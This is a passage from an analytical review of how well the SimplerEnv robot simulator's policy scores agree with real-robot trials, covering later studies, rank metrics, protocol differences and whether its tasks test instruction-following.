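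In simulation, the success rates of the policy without augmentation average 0.898 on the can task and 0.500 on the task of moving objects, across the base scene and all variants except camera pose. These are exactly the Variant Aggregation scores of RT-1 (Converged), so it is almost certainly the same checkpoint. We don't know whether Xie and colleagues tested that checkpoint on the real robot.

The labels affect Li and colleagues' claim that simulation captures how augmentation changes a policy's sensitivity. Even if their labels are right, the evidence is mixed. Going by the published sizes, augmentation makes the policy more sensitive to backgrounds and less sensitive to distractors and camera pose, in both simulation and reality. Simulation and reality disagree on lighting and table texture. With augmentation, the effect of a new table texture falls from 0.389 to 0.167 on the real robot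 but rises from 0.144 to 0.189 in simulation.

Li and colleagues also split the table textures into two kinds. Solid colours reduced success by an average of 4% in reality and 2% in simulation, and patterns reduced it by 25% in reality and 24% in simulation. This match is more detailed than any in the table above, but the two policies' real drops for table texture average 28 points, which is more than the real drop for either kind. The split probably comes from separate trials, which the paper doesn't describe.

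### Predicting the effect of a wrapped arm

Li and colleagues already had the real-robot results when they compared the effects of shifts, but they also ran one test in the opposite order. In simulation, they had noticed that Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. Its success rate on the can task ranged from 0.000 to 0.293 across the tuned and untuned colourings, while that of RT-1-X, trained on the same Open X-Embodiment dataset, stayed between 0.507 and 0.653. If this difference held on the real robot, changing the arm's appearance should reduce Octo-Base's success rate more than RT-1-X's.

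With the real arm covered in gift wrapping paper, Octo-Base's success rate on the can task fell from 0.293 to 0.000, and RT-1-X's fell from 0.760 to 0.520.

The result agrees with the prediction, but how strongly depends on how we measure the loss. Octo-Base lost 29 percentage points and RT-1-X lost 24, a difference well within the noise if each rate comes from 75 trials (our calculation). In proportion, Octo-Base lost all of its successes and RT-1-X lost about a third. The proportional comparison seems fairer here, because Octo-Base had only 29 points to lose.

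With two policies, a guess about which one suffers more is right half the time, so the outcome alone proves little. The test is more persuasive than those odds suggest because Li and colleagues predicted a general weakness from a few simulated colours and then found it with real gift wrap, a kind of change they hadn't simulated. It's the only such test in the paper, and it would be worth repeating with more policies and a shift other than arm colour.

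### Robustness score or estimate of real performance?

Li and colleagues introduced Variant Aggregation to get a more faithful estimate of how well a policy performs on the real robot, and they judged it by the same MMRV and r as Visual Matching. The *SimplerEnv* documentation likewise lists the two as alternative setups for real-to-sim evaluation. Later papers that use SimplerEnv as a benchmark often report both scores but treat the Variant Aggregation score as a measure of robustness instead.

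The Variant Aggregation score is an average success rate across the variants, so a policy can score high because it is robust or because it is good at the task to begin with. There is still some basis for reading the score as a measure of robustness. A policy that fails whenever the room changes will get a low average, and the variants are the same scenes that Li and colleagues used to study distribution shifts. Their project page also recommends SimplerEnv for analysing robustness to lighting, backgrounds and table textures. But all of their evidence on robustness concerns changes from a baseline, which an average does not measure.

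The two RT-1 policies' success rates at moving objects show that a higher average across scenes does not necessarily mean a policy is more robust. In the base scene, the policy without augmentation succeeds in 46.7% of rollouts and the one with augmentation in 38.3%. Averaged over all eight scenes, the rates are 50.0% and 42.3% (our calculation). Both averages are three to four points above the base-scene rates, so the gap between the policies is nearly the same as in the base scene.

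Subtracting the Variant Aggregation score from the Visual Matching score doesn't measure robustness either, because the two setups differ in more than the variations. Visual Matching uses a photograph and tuned arm colours, while Variant Aggregation uses a rendered room. RT-2-X scores higher under Variant Aggregation in all four Google Robot task families, so the subtraction would imply that disturbing the policy's surroundings improves its performance.

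The average also depends on which shifts it includes. Variant Aggregation leaves out camera pose, the shift that lowered performance the most in both simulation and reality. Including the two camera-pose variants would lower RT-1 (Converged)'s score on the can task from 0.898 to 0.765 (our calculation), assuming that RT-1 (Converged) is the policy without augmentation. Because a single average isn't enough to compare the robustness of two policies, a developer also needs each policy's base score and its change under each shift, which the SimplerEnv scenes can provide.

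## Whether the agreement holds for newer policies

Li and colleagues compared SimplerEnv with real trials in 2024, mostly using versions of RT-1 and Octo. Two later studies made the comparison with newer VLA policies and found much weaker agreement. They also changed the tasks and scenes, and one used a different robot, so the newer policies may not be the only reason the agreement was weaker.

### AutoEval's trials on the WidowX

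*AutoEval* describes a system that tests policies on real WidowX arms with little human help. After each attempt, an image-and-text model fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled photos classifies the attempt as a success or failure. A second policy, trained on 50 to 100 demonstrations, then puts the objects back. If this reset fails several times in a row, the system messages a person. In one 24-hour run, the system completed about 850 trials and needed help three times.

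The AutoEval team tested six policies, all of which had BridgeData V2 in their training data:

- OpenVLA, a VLA policy with 7 billion parameters
- Open-π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence
- MiniVLA, a smaller VLA policy
- Octo, in a version with 27 million parameters
- SuSIE, which generates an image of the next subgoal and has a small policy move the arm towards it
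- SuSIE-LL, that small policy on its own

Each policy attempted each task 50 times in human-run trials, 50 times in automated trials and, for four of the five tasks, 50 times in SimplerEnv. The fifth task, folding a cloth, had no simulated version because the simulator didn't support deformable objects. Of the other four, only putting the eggplant in the basket came with SimplerEnv. The team added the reverse task to the same sink scene. They built the drawer scene by following the SimplerEnv guide, using a matching background and a 3D model with the drawer's exact dimensions.

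In the policy rows, each cell shows successes in 50 human-run real trials first, then successes in 50 SimplerEnv rollouts.

| | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant to basket | Eggplant to sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 40 / 32 | 46 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Open-π0 | 24 / 34 | 45 / 24 | 7 / 45 | 47 / 6 |
| MiniVLA | 32 / 30 | 49 / 23 | 38 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| SuSIE | 2 / 0 | 13 / 41 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
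| Octo | 0 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 3 |
| SuSIE-LL | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SimplerEnv: r | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| SimplerEnv: MMRV | 0.153 | 0.457 | 0.217 | 0.000 |
| Automated trials: r | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Automated trials: MMRV | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The paper plots SimplerEnv's r and MMRV but doesn't give the values, so we calculated the last four rows from the counts. For the automated trials, the same calculation over all five tasks gives an average r of 0.942 and an average MMRV of 0.015, which match the published averages. Over its four tasks, SimplerEnv has an average r of 0.55 and an average MMRV of 0.207.

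SimplerEnv does well on two of the tasks, but the sink result is weak evidence. Open-π0 was the only policy that succeeded on the sink task with the real robot, so any simulator that ranked that policy first would have an MMRV of zero.

The automated trials may look slightly better than they are. On both eggplant tasks, the automated and human-run counts are identical for all six policies. Independent trials would produce identical counts less than one time in a thousand (our calculation), so some of these counts may come from the same rollouts. On the cloth task, the automated system counted 12 successes for Open-π0, but the human-run trials had only 3. Neither problem affects SimplerEnv's figures, which depend on the human-run counts.

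### The gap affects policies unequally

*AutoEval* concludes that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others. These uneven effects can change how the policies rank. On the drawer-closing task, the three VLA policies each succeed in 45 to 49 real trials, but in simulation OpenVLA falls to 2 and the other two fall to 23 and 24. SuSIE rises from 13 successes in real trials to 41 in simulation, where it ranks first.

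The gap between simulated and real scores also varies by task for the same policy, so a developer can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Open-π0 put the eggplant in the basket 7 times in reality and 45 times in simulation, but moved it to the sink 47 times in reality and 6 times in simulation. Averaged over the two tasks, its scores would appear to agree almost perfectly, at 54% in reality and 51% in simulation. The reversal probably isn't the result of two swapped columns, because no other policy shows it and the paper's text also describes Open-π0 as failing the sink task in simulation.

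Open-π0's two differences, 0.76 and 0.82, are too large to be noise. With 50 trials on each side, the standard error of a difference is at most 0.10.

In 2024, SimplerEnv correctly ordered 32 of the 33 pairs of Google Robot policies whose real success rates differed by 20 points or more. In the AutoEval trials, it correctly ordered 26 of 31 pairs with gaps that large (our calculation), so its mistakes are no longer limited to policies that perform about equally well.

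SuSIE alone accounts for most of the ranking error on the drawer-closing task. Without it, MMRV falls from 0.457 to 0.036 (our calculation). Even so, the simulator may not handle the VLA policies well on this task. OpenVLA's drop from 46 successes to 2 barely affects MMRV, because the three VLA policies perform so similarly in reality that ranking them wrongly adds little to it.

### OpenVLA's published score beside its real trials

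A developer choosing between OpenVLA and Octo by their average SimplerEnv scores would have picked the policy that did much worse in real-robot trials on BridgeData tasks. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which introduces a newer policy, lists OpenVLA at an average of 4.2% on the four standard WidowX tasks, while Octo-Small's 2024 scores average 29.5%. In AutoEval's human-run trials, OpenVLA succeeded in 99 of 250 attempts across five tasks, and Octo in 2.

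Opening and closing drawers accounts for 86 of OpenVLA's 99 successes, but the standard WidowX tasks include no drawers. OpenVLA's low average on those tasks may be accurate for spoons, carrots, blocks and eggplants, but it doesn't predict how well the policy does other tasks on a WidowX.

Only the eggplant and basket task appears in both sets. *World Tokens* (2026), another recent policy paper, supplies the published score for π0.

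| Policy | SimplerEnv, published | SimplerEnv, AutoEval's run | Real, human-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 12.5% | 2% | 2% |
| π0 (AutoEval: Open-π0) | 62.5% | 90% | 14% |
| Octo-Small | 56.9% | 12% | 0% |

The protocols differ. OpenVLA's 12.5% is consistent with 3 successes in 24 trials, while AutoEval used 50 trials and allowed up to 100 steps on the sink tasks. Open-π0 is a reproduction trained on BridgeData V2, so its scores may not match those of other π0 checkpoints.

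The Octo row is the most puzzling. AutoEval tested the small version, judging by its 27 million parameters. Octo-Small succeeded in 43% of the 2024 real trials of this task, but in none at AutoEval's station. Results can evidently differ as much between two real setups as between a simulator and a real robot. Octo-Small's simulated score also fell, from 56.9% to 12%, although AutoEval reused the existing sink scene. Something else must have changed between the two simulated tests, perhaps the starting positions, the step limit or the code that connects the policy to the simulator. Some of the mismatch between AutoEval's simulated and real results could therefore come from how the team ran SimplerEnv.

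### Five VLA policies on another robot

In June 2026, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared SimplerEnv with two other simulated benchmarks, REALM and VLA-Arena. It tested five VLA policies: π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T N1.6 and N1.7 from NVIDIA. The real robot was a DROID setup, a standard platform built around a seven-joint Franka arm.

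The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks, such as picking up, rotating, opening and closing objects, under four kinds of change. Vision changes altered blur, contrast and lighting. Layout changes moved the objects, language changes reworded the instruction, and behaviour changes introduced objects the policy hadn't seen. For every combination of policy, task and change, the researchers ran 20 rollouts in simulation and five on the real robot, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

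| Change | SimplerEnv: ρ | r | MMRV | REALM: ρ | r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.700 | 0.701 | 0.102 | 0.600 | 0.672 | 0.046 |
| Layout | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.056 | 0.900 | 0.865 | 0.008 |
| Language | 0.200 | 0.086 | 0.226 | 0.600 | 0.722 | 0.042 |
| Behaviour | – | – | – | 0.700 | 0.882 | 0.023 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

VLA-Arena lies between the two, with averages of 0.575, 0.725 and 0.060. SimplerEnv's averages cover only three kinds of change because it has no setting for unseen objects. This doesn't explain its worse results, since over the same three kinds REALM's average r is still 0.75 and its average MMRV is 0.032 (our calculation). Under vision changes, however, SimplerEnv has the highest rank correlation of the three benchmarks.

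The rankings, from best to worst, show where SimplerEnv goes wrong.

| Change | Real robot | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | N1.7, π0.5, π0, N1.6, π0-FAST | N1.7, N1.6, π0.5, π0, π0-FAST |
| Layout | π0.5, π0, N1.7, π0-FAST, N1.6 | N1.7, π0.5, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST |
| Language | π0.5, π0, π0-FAST, N1.7, N1.6 | π0.5, N1.7, N1.6, π0, π0-FAST |

GR00T N1.6 beats π0 in simulation but loses to it on the real robot under every kind of change. The simulator seems to give GR00T N1.6 a consistent advantage, much like the unequal gap in the AutoEval trials.

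Published WidowX scores show a similar pattern. *NoTVLA* (2025) lists π0 at 27.1%, and *VP-VLA* (2026) lists GR00T N1.6 at 57.1%, the same as π0.5. However, the WidowX and DROID checkpoints were trained for different robots, so the real-robot DROID rankings don't show that the WidowX scores are wrong.

### How far five real rollouts can go

Each policy has only five real rollouts per task for each kind of change, which is very few, but each ranking combines several tasks. When a ranking uses all nine tasks, each policy has 45 real rollouts for each kind of change, and the standard error of the difference between two policies' mean scores is at most about 0.105 (our calculation).

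The language result is too large to dismiss as noise. SimplerEnv ranks four pairs of policies in the wrong order, and these pairs include every policy except π0.5. The MMRV is 0.226 over five policies, so the largest violations for the other four must average 0.28. None of these violations can exceed the real gap between π0 and GR00T N1.6, which SimplerEnv ranks in the wrong order, so that gap must be at least 28 percentage points (our calculation). Under layout changes, however, the same two policies differ by at most 14 points on the real robot, and much of the disagreement could be chance.

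Five policies are also too few to establish the averages. A random ordering of five policies reaches SimplerEnv's best ρ, 0.7, about one time in nine, and reaches 0.3 about one time in three. The three rows aren't independent tests, because they use the same policies. The study shows a serious error about GR00T N1.6, but it's much less certain that SimplerEnv would be worse than REALM with other policies.

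It's also unclear how closely the tests resemble normal use of SimplerEnv. *A Practical Recipe* matches each simulated task to a real one with the same required skill and success criterion, but it doesn't state which robot SimplerEnv simulated. Two rotation tasks had no SimplerEnv version because there was no suitable training data. For new simulated tasks, the researchers collected demonstrations and fine-tuned all the policies on them. They also added changes that a benchmark lacked, and used the same templates to reword instructions in all three simulators. The language row therefore covers instructions that SimplerEnv's creators never checked against real-robot results.

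To check whether imperfect task matching could explain the results, the researchers replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The success rates changed, but the policies stayed in the same order. They conclude that simulator fidelity matters more than the exact object. That conclusion is reasonable for similar objects within REALM, but they tested only one task and didn't change the robot or simulator.

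### Which changes hurt the most

The same study also asks whether a simulator makes policies fail under the same conditions as reality does. For one policy, let $S_d$ be its success rate under change d. Its normalised sensitivity to that change is

$$I_d=\frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'}-S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'}-\min_{d'} S_{d'}}$$

The least damaging change gets 0 and the most damaging one gets 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

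| Change | Real robot | SimplerEnv | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.008 | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.644 |
| Language | 0.241 | 0.340 | 0.473 |
| Behaviour | 1.000 | – | 1.000 |

Vision changes are almost always the least damaging kind on the real robot, but they are often among the more damaging in SimplerEnv. This is consistent with the 2024 tests, in which some policies reacted strongly to the colour of the simulated arm. A policy that barely copes with an artificial-looking image may fail when blur or odd lighting degrades it further.

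The SimplerEnv column isn't directly comparable with the others, because its numbers come from ranking three changes instead of four. If we leave behaviour out of the real results as well, we estimate that layout rises to about 1, language rises to about 0.35, and vision stays near zero. SimplerEnv's number then matches the real one for language, but is too low for layout and still far too high for vision.

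Normalised sensitivity measures how much a change hurts a policy relative to other changes, not how much performance the policy loses. Success rates of 50%, 48% and 46% give the middle change a sensitivity of 0.5, and so do rates of 80%, 50% and 20%. The 0.540 therefore shows that vision changes hurt too much relative to the other changes, but the absolute loss could be small.

### Policies with a wrist camera

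Many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, and SimplerEnv can't supply the wrist view because its backgrounds are still photographs. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that this rules out testing most current generalist policies in SimplerEnv. They also claim that SimplerEnv scores correlate poorly with real performance for recent policies, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't test SimplerEnv themselves.

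The five policies in *A Practical Recipe* come from families that can use wrist images, and the paper's training settings for GR00T include a wrist image. If the SimplerEnv tests omitted that image or rendered it without a photographed background, the policies received different input in simulation than on the real robot. That could lower the agreement between simulated and real results, and it might affect GR00T and π0 differently.

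### RobotArena ∞ and the choice of scenes

Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RobotArena ∞* that SimplerEnv's four WidowX scenes are too few. Their system automatically turns a video of a robot demonstration into a simulated scene, using generative models to reconstruct the objects and an optimisation program to estimate the camera position. They used it to build 70 scenes from BridgeData V2 and compared several VLA policies on these scenes and on their own reproduction of SimplerEnv's four.

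All the policies scored substantially higher on the SimplerEnv scenes. Jangir and colleagues suggest that SimplerEnv may overestimate performance because it has so few scenes and people selected them. That's plausible, but both sets of scores come from simulation, and only real trials could distinguish this explanation from others. The 70 scenes could contain harder tasks, or the automatic reconstruction could make them less realistic and therefore harder than the real scenes.

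*RobotArena ∞* includes one check against a real robot, using its own scenes. Jangir and colleagues recreated a carrot and plate task in simulation and reality and ran three policies. RoboVLM and SpatialVLA succeeded in both settings, and Octo failed in both because it couldn't grasp the carrot. A random guess at which one of the three would fail has a one in three chance of being right. Because the results are only pass or fail, they also can't show whether the simulation ranks the two successful policies correctly.

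### Policies tuned on simulator data

The 2024 policies trained only on real data. A policy that has seen simulated images may score higher in SimplerEnv just because it has learned to handle them. Whether its score then predicts real-robot results better or worse seems to depend on how much simulated data it sees.

Jain and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on simulated data improves the agreement. They reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions from camera scans, but simulation couldn't rank the policies accurately without tuning. They then fine-tuned every policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 scenes that weren't part of the test. After this, the correlation (r) between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 over six test environments and was at least 0.81 in each. Earlier tests with real robot motion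 and simulated images had shown that the images caused most of the remaining error, so the tuning probably works by making the policies less sensitive to small visual differences. Much longer tuning made the agreement worse.

*A Practical Recipe* reports the same pattern in REALM. Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and lowered MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' sensitivity to the different changes matched reality less well than with no tuning, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Some policies got worse at stacking a cube after tuning, although the overall agreement improved. The researchers identified ten as the best number by comparing with the same real results, so the improvement may be smaller for new policies.

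Neither test used SimplerEnv, and both gave all policies the same simulated data. Published SimplerEnv comparisons don't have to do this. If one policy has trained on simulator data and another hasn't, the first may lead only because it has adapted to the scenes. The action-selection method of Ye and colleagues has this problem because it uses a model trained partly on SimplerEnv data. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in the test scenes could also teach a policy to exploit flaws in the simulated contacts, which wouldn't help on a real arm. Interpreting the scores of policies such as *Green-VLA* (2026), which reached about 80% on the WidowX tasks after a stage of reinforcement learning, therefore requires knowing where that stage took place.

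### Scores near the ceiling

The 2024 WidowX policies averaged less than 30% in simulation, but newer ones score far higher. The policy in *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* averages 73.9% on the WidowX, and *World Tokens* reports 71.5% on the WidowX and 82.1% on the Google Robot. We calculate a WidowX average of 87.5% for *LatBot* (2025) from the improvements it reports over two earlier policies.

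These averages still leave some room for higher scores, but several individual tasks leave little or none. World Tokens succeeds in 95% of eggplant rollouts, and SpatialVLA scores 100% on that task but at most 29.2% on the other three. Even if a policy succeeds in all 24 of 24 trials, its true success rate could be as low as 88% (at 95% confidence). A developer therefore can't tell two policies apart on a task where both score this high, even if one is clearly better in the real world.

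Jain and colleagues tested policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which developers usually fine-tune policies before testing them. They fine-tuned their policies on LIBERO's demonstrations and ran 4,500 rollouts for each. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. More rollouts would hardly have helped, because the tasks had become too easy to show the differences.

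Changes to the test can also push scores towards 100%. According to *H-VLA* (2026), the evaluation setup for the X-VLA policy allows 1,200 steps per WidowX rollout instead of 60, ends the rollout as soon as the policy succeeds, and moves the camera for the eggplant task. At five commands per second, the longer limit gives the policy four minutes instead of 12 seconds. A policy with a 30% chance of success in each 12-second attempt would almost certainly succeed within four minutes if it could start afresh after every failure.

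Scores also depend on whether a rollout stops at the first success. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) checks success at the 60th frame, so a carrot that rolls off the plate before then counts as a failure, while an early stop would count the same rollout as a success. Other papers differ in smaller ways. *Green-VLA* uses 80 steps and averages seven runs, and *StarVLA* (2026) averages five complete reruns because scores vary noticeably between runs. The 2024 correlations don't cover tables that mix scores from these protocols.

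### What SimplerEnv promised

Li and colleagues aimed only for relative agreement, on scenes they had matched to particular real setups. Their claim isn't contradicted by lower scores on 70 other scenes or by OpenVLA's failure on a drawer they never simulated. The AutoEval trials used a real sink at a different station from the one in the original scene, and the June 2026 study used a different robot. Neither study ran newer policies both in the 2024 scenes and on the real setups those scenes copy, which would be the fairest test of the original claim.

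This defence has limits. SimplerEnv was supposed to preserve the order of policies, but on the eggplant and basket task it scored Open-π0 far above MiniVLA, which did better on the real robot. The AutoEval team also followed the guide that Li and colleagues published to help others build scenes. Most importantly, developers now compare new policies by their scores on the original scenes, often without any real trials. The 2024 results support such comparisons only if the simulator's flaws affect newer policies in roughly the same way, and in the AutoEval trials they didn't.

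## Which instructions the agreement covers

A policy that ignores its instruction can still succeed if the scene leaves only one obvious thing to do. Most tasks in the 2024 paired trials use such scenes, so the agreement between their simulated and real scores is weak evidence that simulation can measure how well a policy follows instructions.

### When a task depends on the words

A task tests whether a policy uses the words only if the same starting image comes with different instructions. Suppose an image comes equally often with k instructions, $\ell_1$ to $\ell_k$, and no outcome satisfies two of them. A policy that ignores the words behaves the same way whichever instruction it receives, so

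$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{outcome satisfies }\ell_j)\;\le\;\frac{1}{k}$$

Such a policy can score 100% when each image has one instruction, but it can't average more than 50% when each image has two, however good its grasping is. We calculated this maximum score for each of the original tasks.

| Task | Instructions per starting image | Ceiling without using the words | Best real success rate | Pearson r |
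|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick coke can | 1 | 100% | 92% | 0.976 |
| Move near | 6 | 17% | 73% | 0.855 |
| Open drawer | 3, if all start closed | 33% | 81% | 0.983 |
| Close drawer | 1 to 3, depending on which start open | 33% to 100% | 93% | 0.768 |
| Open top drawer, place apple | 1 fixed sequence | 100% | 41% | 0.969 |
| Each WidowX task | 1 | 100% | 13% to 43% | 0.575 to 1.000 |

In the can task, the instruction is always "pick coke can". The can is the only object on the table by default, though some Variant Aggregation scenes add others. The RT-1 policy trained only on can-picking demonstrations could learn its task without using the instruction, yet it succeeded in most real trials and simulation ranked it correctly.

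Each WidowX scene contains two objects, such as a spoon and a towel, and always comes with the same instruction. A policy that has learned to put spoons on towels doesn't need the instruction. Even in the block task, where the robot could stack the yellow block on the green one, the instruction is always to put green on yellow. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jang and colleagues that policies can often complete the standard SimplerEnv tasks without language instructions.

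In the move near task, success depends on the instruction, because each arrangement of objects comes with six different ones. A policy that ignored the instructions could succeed in about 10 of the 60 real trials. Five of the six policies did better than that on the real robot, so they must have used the instructions. In simulation, only four policies beat that rate, because Octo-Base almost always failed.

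### The drawers and the apple

Li and colleagues don't describe how the cabinet looks at the start of a trial, which determines whether the drawer tasks depend on the instruction's words. In trials where the robot must open a drawer, that drawer has to start closed. If the other two are also closed, the image doesn't show which one to open, and a policy that ignores the words can open the right one in at most a third of trials (unless it opens several). On the real robot, RT-1 (Converged), RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X succeeded more often than that, RT-2-X matched that rate, and the other two policies scored lower.

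If only the target drawer is open at the start of a closing task, the image shows what to do and where, so the policy can push whatever sticks out without using the instruction. The closing scores can therefore count as evidence about instructions only if more than one of the three drawers starts open, because the policy then needs the instruction to choose between them.

The apple task switches its instruction from "open top drawer" to "place apple into top drawer" during the rollout. Because the order never varies, the switch may not test whether a policy responds to the new words. The policy could go by the image alone, opening the drawer while it is closed and placing the apple once it is open. A policy that opens the drawer but doesn't signal that it has finished also has to wait for the second instruction, a difficulty unrelated to understanding.

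Only the correlations for move near, drawer opening and perhaps drawer closing could therefore test instruction-following. Even these depend on both how well the policies follow instructions and how well they move objects. A policy may fail because it reaches for the wrong can or because it knocks over the right one, and Li and colleagues report only success rates for these tasks, which don't distinguish these failures. Their simulator could rank the policies correctly because it reproduces differences in grasping, even if it distorts how the policies respond to instructions.

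The range of wording is narrow too. By our count, the eight task families use 38 different instructions, and 26 of them follow the pattern "move X near Y". None of the paired trials used rephrased instructions. In the June 2026 study, which tested newer policies with rephrased instructions, the correlation between SimplerEnv and real scores was only r = 0.086.

### A constructed example with two policies

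In a hypothetical example, policy A reaches for whatever object the instruction names, while policy B ignores the instruction and always reaches for the can. Both pick up 80% of the objects they reach for.

| Scene | Instructions | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can alone | Always the can | 80% | 80% |
| Can and sponge | Always the can | 80% | 80% |
| Can and sponge | Half the can, half the sponge | 80% | 40% |

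Policies A and B tie when only the can is on the table. They still tie with a sponge added, as long as every instruction names the can, because B happens to go for the can. If B chose between the objects at random, its success rate would drop to 40% in this setup. When half of the instructions name the sponge, B fails all of those trials and A is clearly ahead.

Suppose a simulator reproduces the can-only scene perfectly, and a developer uses its scores to choose a policy for a real table with both objects and both instructions. The real success rates are 80% for A and 40% for B, while the simulated ones are tied. MMRV against those real scores is 0.20, because the tie counts as a violation only for B. If B finishes one rollout ahead in simulation by chance, MMRV rises to 0.40. Both errors can occur even with flawless physics and images, because only the real task requires the policy to use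 the instruction.

### New wording in familiar scenes

Researchers have since extended SimplerEnv with harder instructions. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced INT-ACT, which has 50 tasks for the simulated WidowX, including the original four. Some tasks replace the objects with ones that don't appear in BridgeData V2, such as a keyboard or a wheel. Others change the wording or add distractors. An instruction may use an unusual verb, specify which object to leave alone, or describe an object instead of naming it ("a purple object" for the eggplant). The common-sense tasks use phrases such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for the carrot.

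Each policy attempts 24 layouts with three random seeds, or 72 rollouts per task. Besides task success and grasping, INT-ACT scores intention, which is correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment. The intention score distinguishes policies that go to the wrong place from those that go to the right object but fail to manipulate it.

Each cell shows the percentage of rollouts with correct intention first, then the percentage with task success.

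| Policy | Original tasks | Unusual verbs | Negation | Object described | Common sense | Common sense and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeData V2 only | 100 / 68.1 | 99.3 / 58.0 | 79.9 / 39.2 | 99.0 / 61.5 | 93.7 / 41.3 | 55.0 / 14.7 |
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0 / 47.6 | 88.9 / 38.5 | 71.9 / 22.2 | 95.5 / 43.1 | 89.5 / 26.4 | 38.9 / 10.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 / 39.6 | 52.1 / 29.2 | 71.9 / 22.9 | 70.8 / 39.6 | 90.5 / 23.2 | 50.8 / 7.5 |
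| Magma | 96.5 / 29.2 | 90.6 / 27.1 | 79.2 / 14.2 | 91.7 / 25.0 | 87.1 / 17.5 | 55.6 / 13.1 |
| Octo-Base | 74.7 / 8.3 | 53.1 / 5.2 | 30.6 / 1.0 | 44.4 / 9.7 | 34.9 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 0.0 |
| Octo-Small | 56.6 / 5.2 | 58.0 / 3.1 | 29.2 / 0.7 | 43.4 / 5.9 | 26.6 / 0.2 | 10.3 / 0.0 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that the VLA policies usually reach the right object but often fail to finish the task. They conclude that pretraining on images and text gives these policies a good idea of what to do, but not the skill to do it in unfamiliar conditions.

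High intention scores are weaker evidence that a policy understands instructions when the scene has only one plausible object to pick up. All four VLA policies score at least 96.5% on the original tasks, where a policy could reach the right object without using the instruction. The tasks with distractors test understanding better, and intention scores on them are no higher than 55.6%. In one of these tasks, the robot has to put orange juice on a plate while an orange is nearby, and all the models often moved the wrong object.

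SpatialVLA's intention score fell from 100% to 52.1% when the instructions used unusual verbs. The baseline scores for these tasks match the original four, so the scenes are apparently the same and only the wording is new. A policy that ignored the words would have kept its score, so the words clearly affected SpatialVLA's behaviour. A policy can therefore be sensitive to language without understanding it, and a stable score in these scenes doesn't prove understanding either.

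Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 on paraphrased instructions. Its intention score then stayed at 98.6% when the verbs changed, but its success rate fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. They questioned PaliGemma, the image-and-text model inside π0, about the reworded tasks. It understood the descriptions and common-sense clues well, though it made some mistakes. This suggests robot training erodes an ability the model already had, although answering a question about an image is an easier test than acting on it.

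Harder instructions can also change the ranking. SpatialVLA beats Magma on the original tasks, but Magma, which trained on image-and-text tasks as well as robot data, is ahead on tasks that combine common-sense wording with distractors. This is a real case of what the constructed example describes, but the harder instructions may not fully explain it, because Magma's lead is about two standard errors by our rough calculation and the two sets of tasks involve partly different objects.

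### Requests that leave the robot to work out the task

The instructions in SimplerEnv-Instruct depart further from the original wording. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced it together with their own policy, InstructVLA, in *Vision-Language-Action Instruction Tuning*. It has 80 tasks and about 1,100 trials, or roughly 14 per task.

Fifty of the tasks vary the instruction by using new verbs, other languages, rephrased sentences or unfamiliar objects. The other 30 require what Yang and colleagues call situated reasoning. For example, someone says they want to clean the table and asks for a suitable tool, and the robot has to pick the sponge. Others require the policy to break a request into steps. Three annotators checked every task for clarity and consistency.

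On task success, InstructVLA outperformed a fine-tuned OpenVLA by 96% and a system in which GPT-4o helped an action-only policy by 29%. These are probably relative improvements rather than percentage points. The second comparison suggests that putting a strong language model in front of a policy doesn't fully solve the problem. Yang and colleagues note that even leading image-and-text models misread robot scenes.

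However, InstructVLA had an advantage because it was trained on 650,000 annotated examples that include rewritten commands and implied goals, much like the benchmark's two groups of tasks. The test tasks use new objects and instructions, so the policy can't have memorised them, but its training included this kind of request. The 96% gain shows that training on similar requests helps with these tasks in simulation. It is less clear how much the gain reflects instruction-following in general.

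### Instructions about how to do a task

"Put the carrot on the plate" tells a robot what to achieve, while "grasp the carrot by the green end" tells it how. SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark that Park and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the second kind. It has three tasks, with 24 rollouts each:

- **Path:** an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction says which side is open. The robot must bring the gripper in from there and leave the same way.
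- **Grasp:** the instruction names the green or the orange end of a carrot long enough to grasp by either.
- **Place:** the instruction names the near or far half of an enlarged towel, and the robot must put the spoon there.

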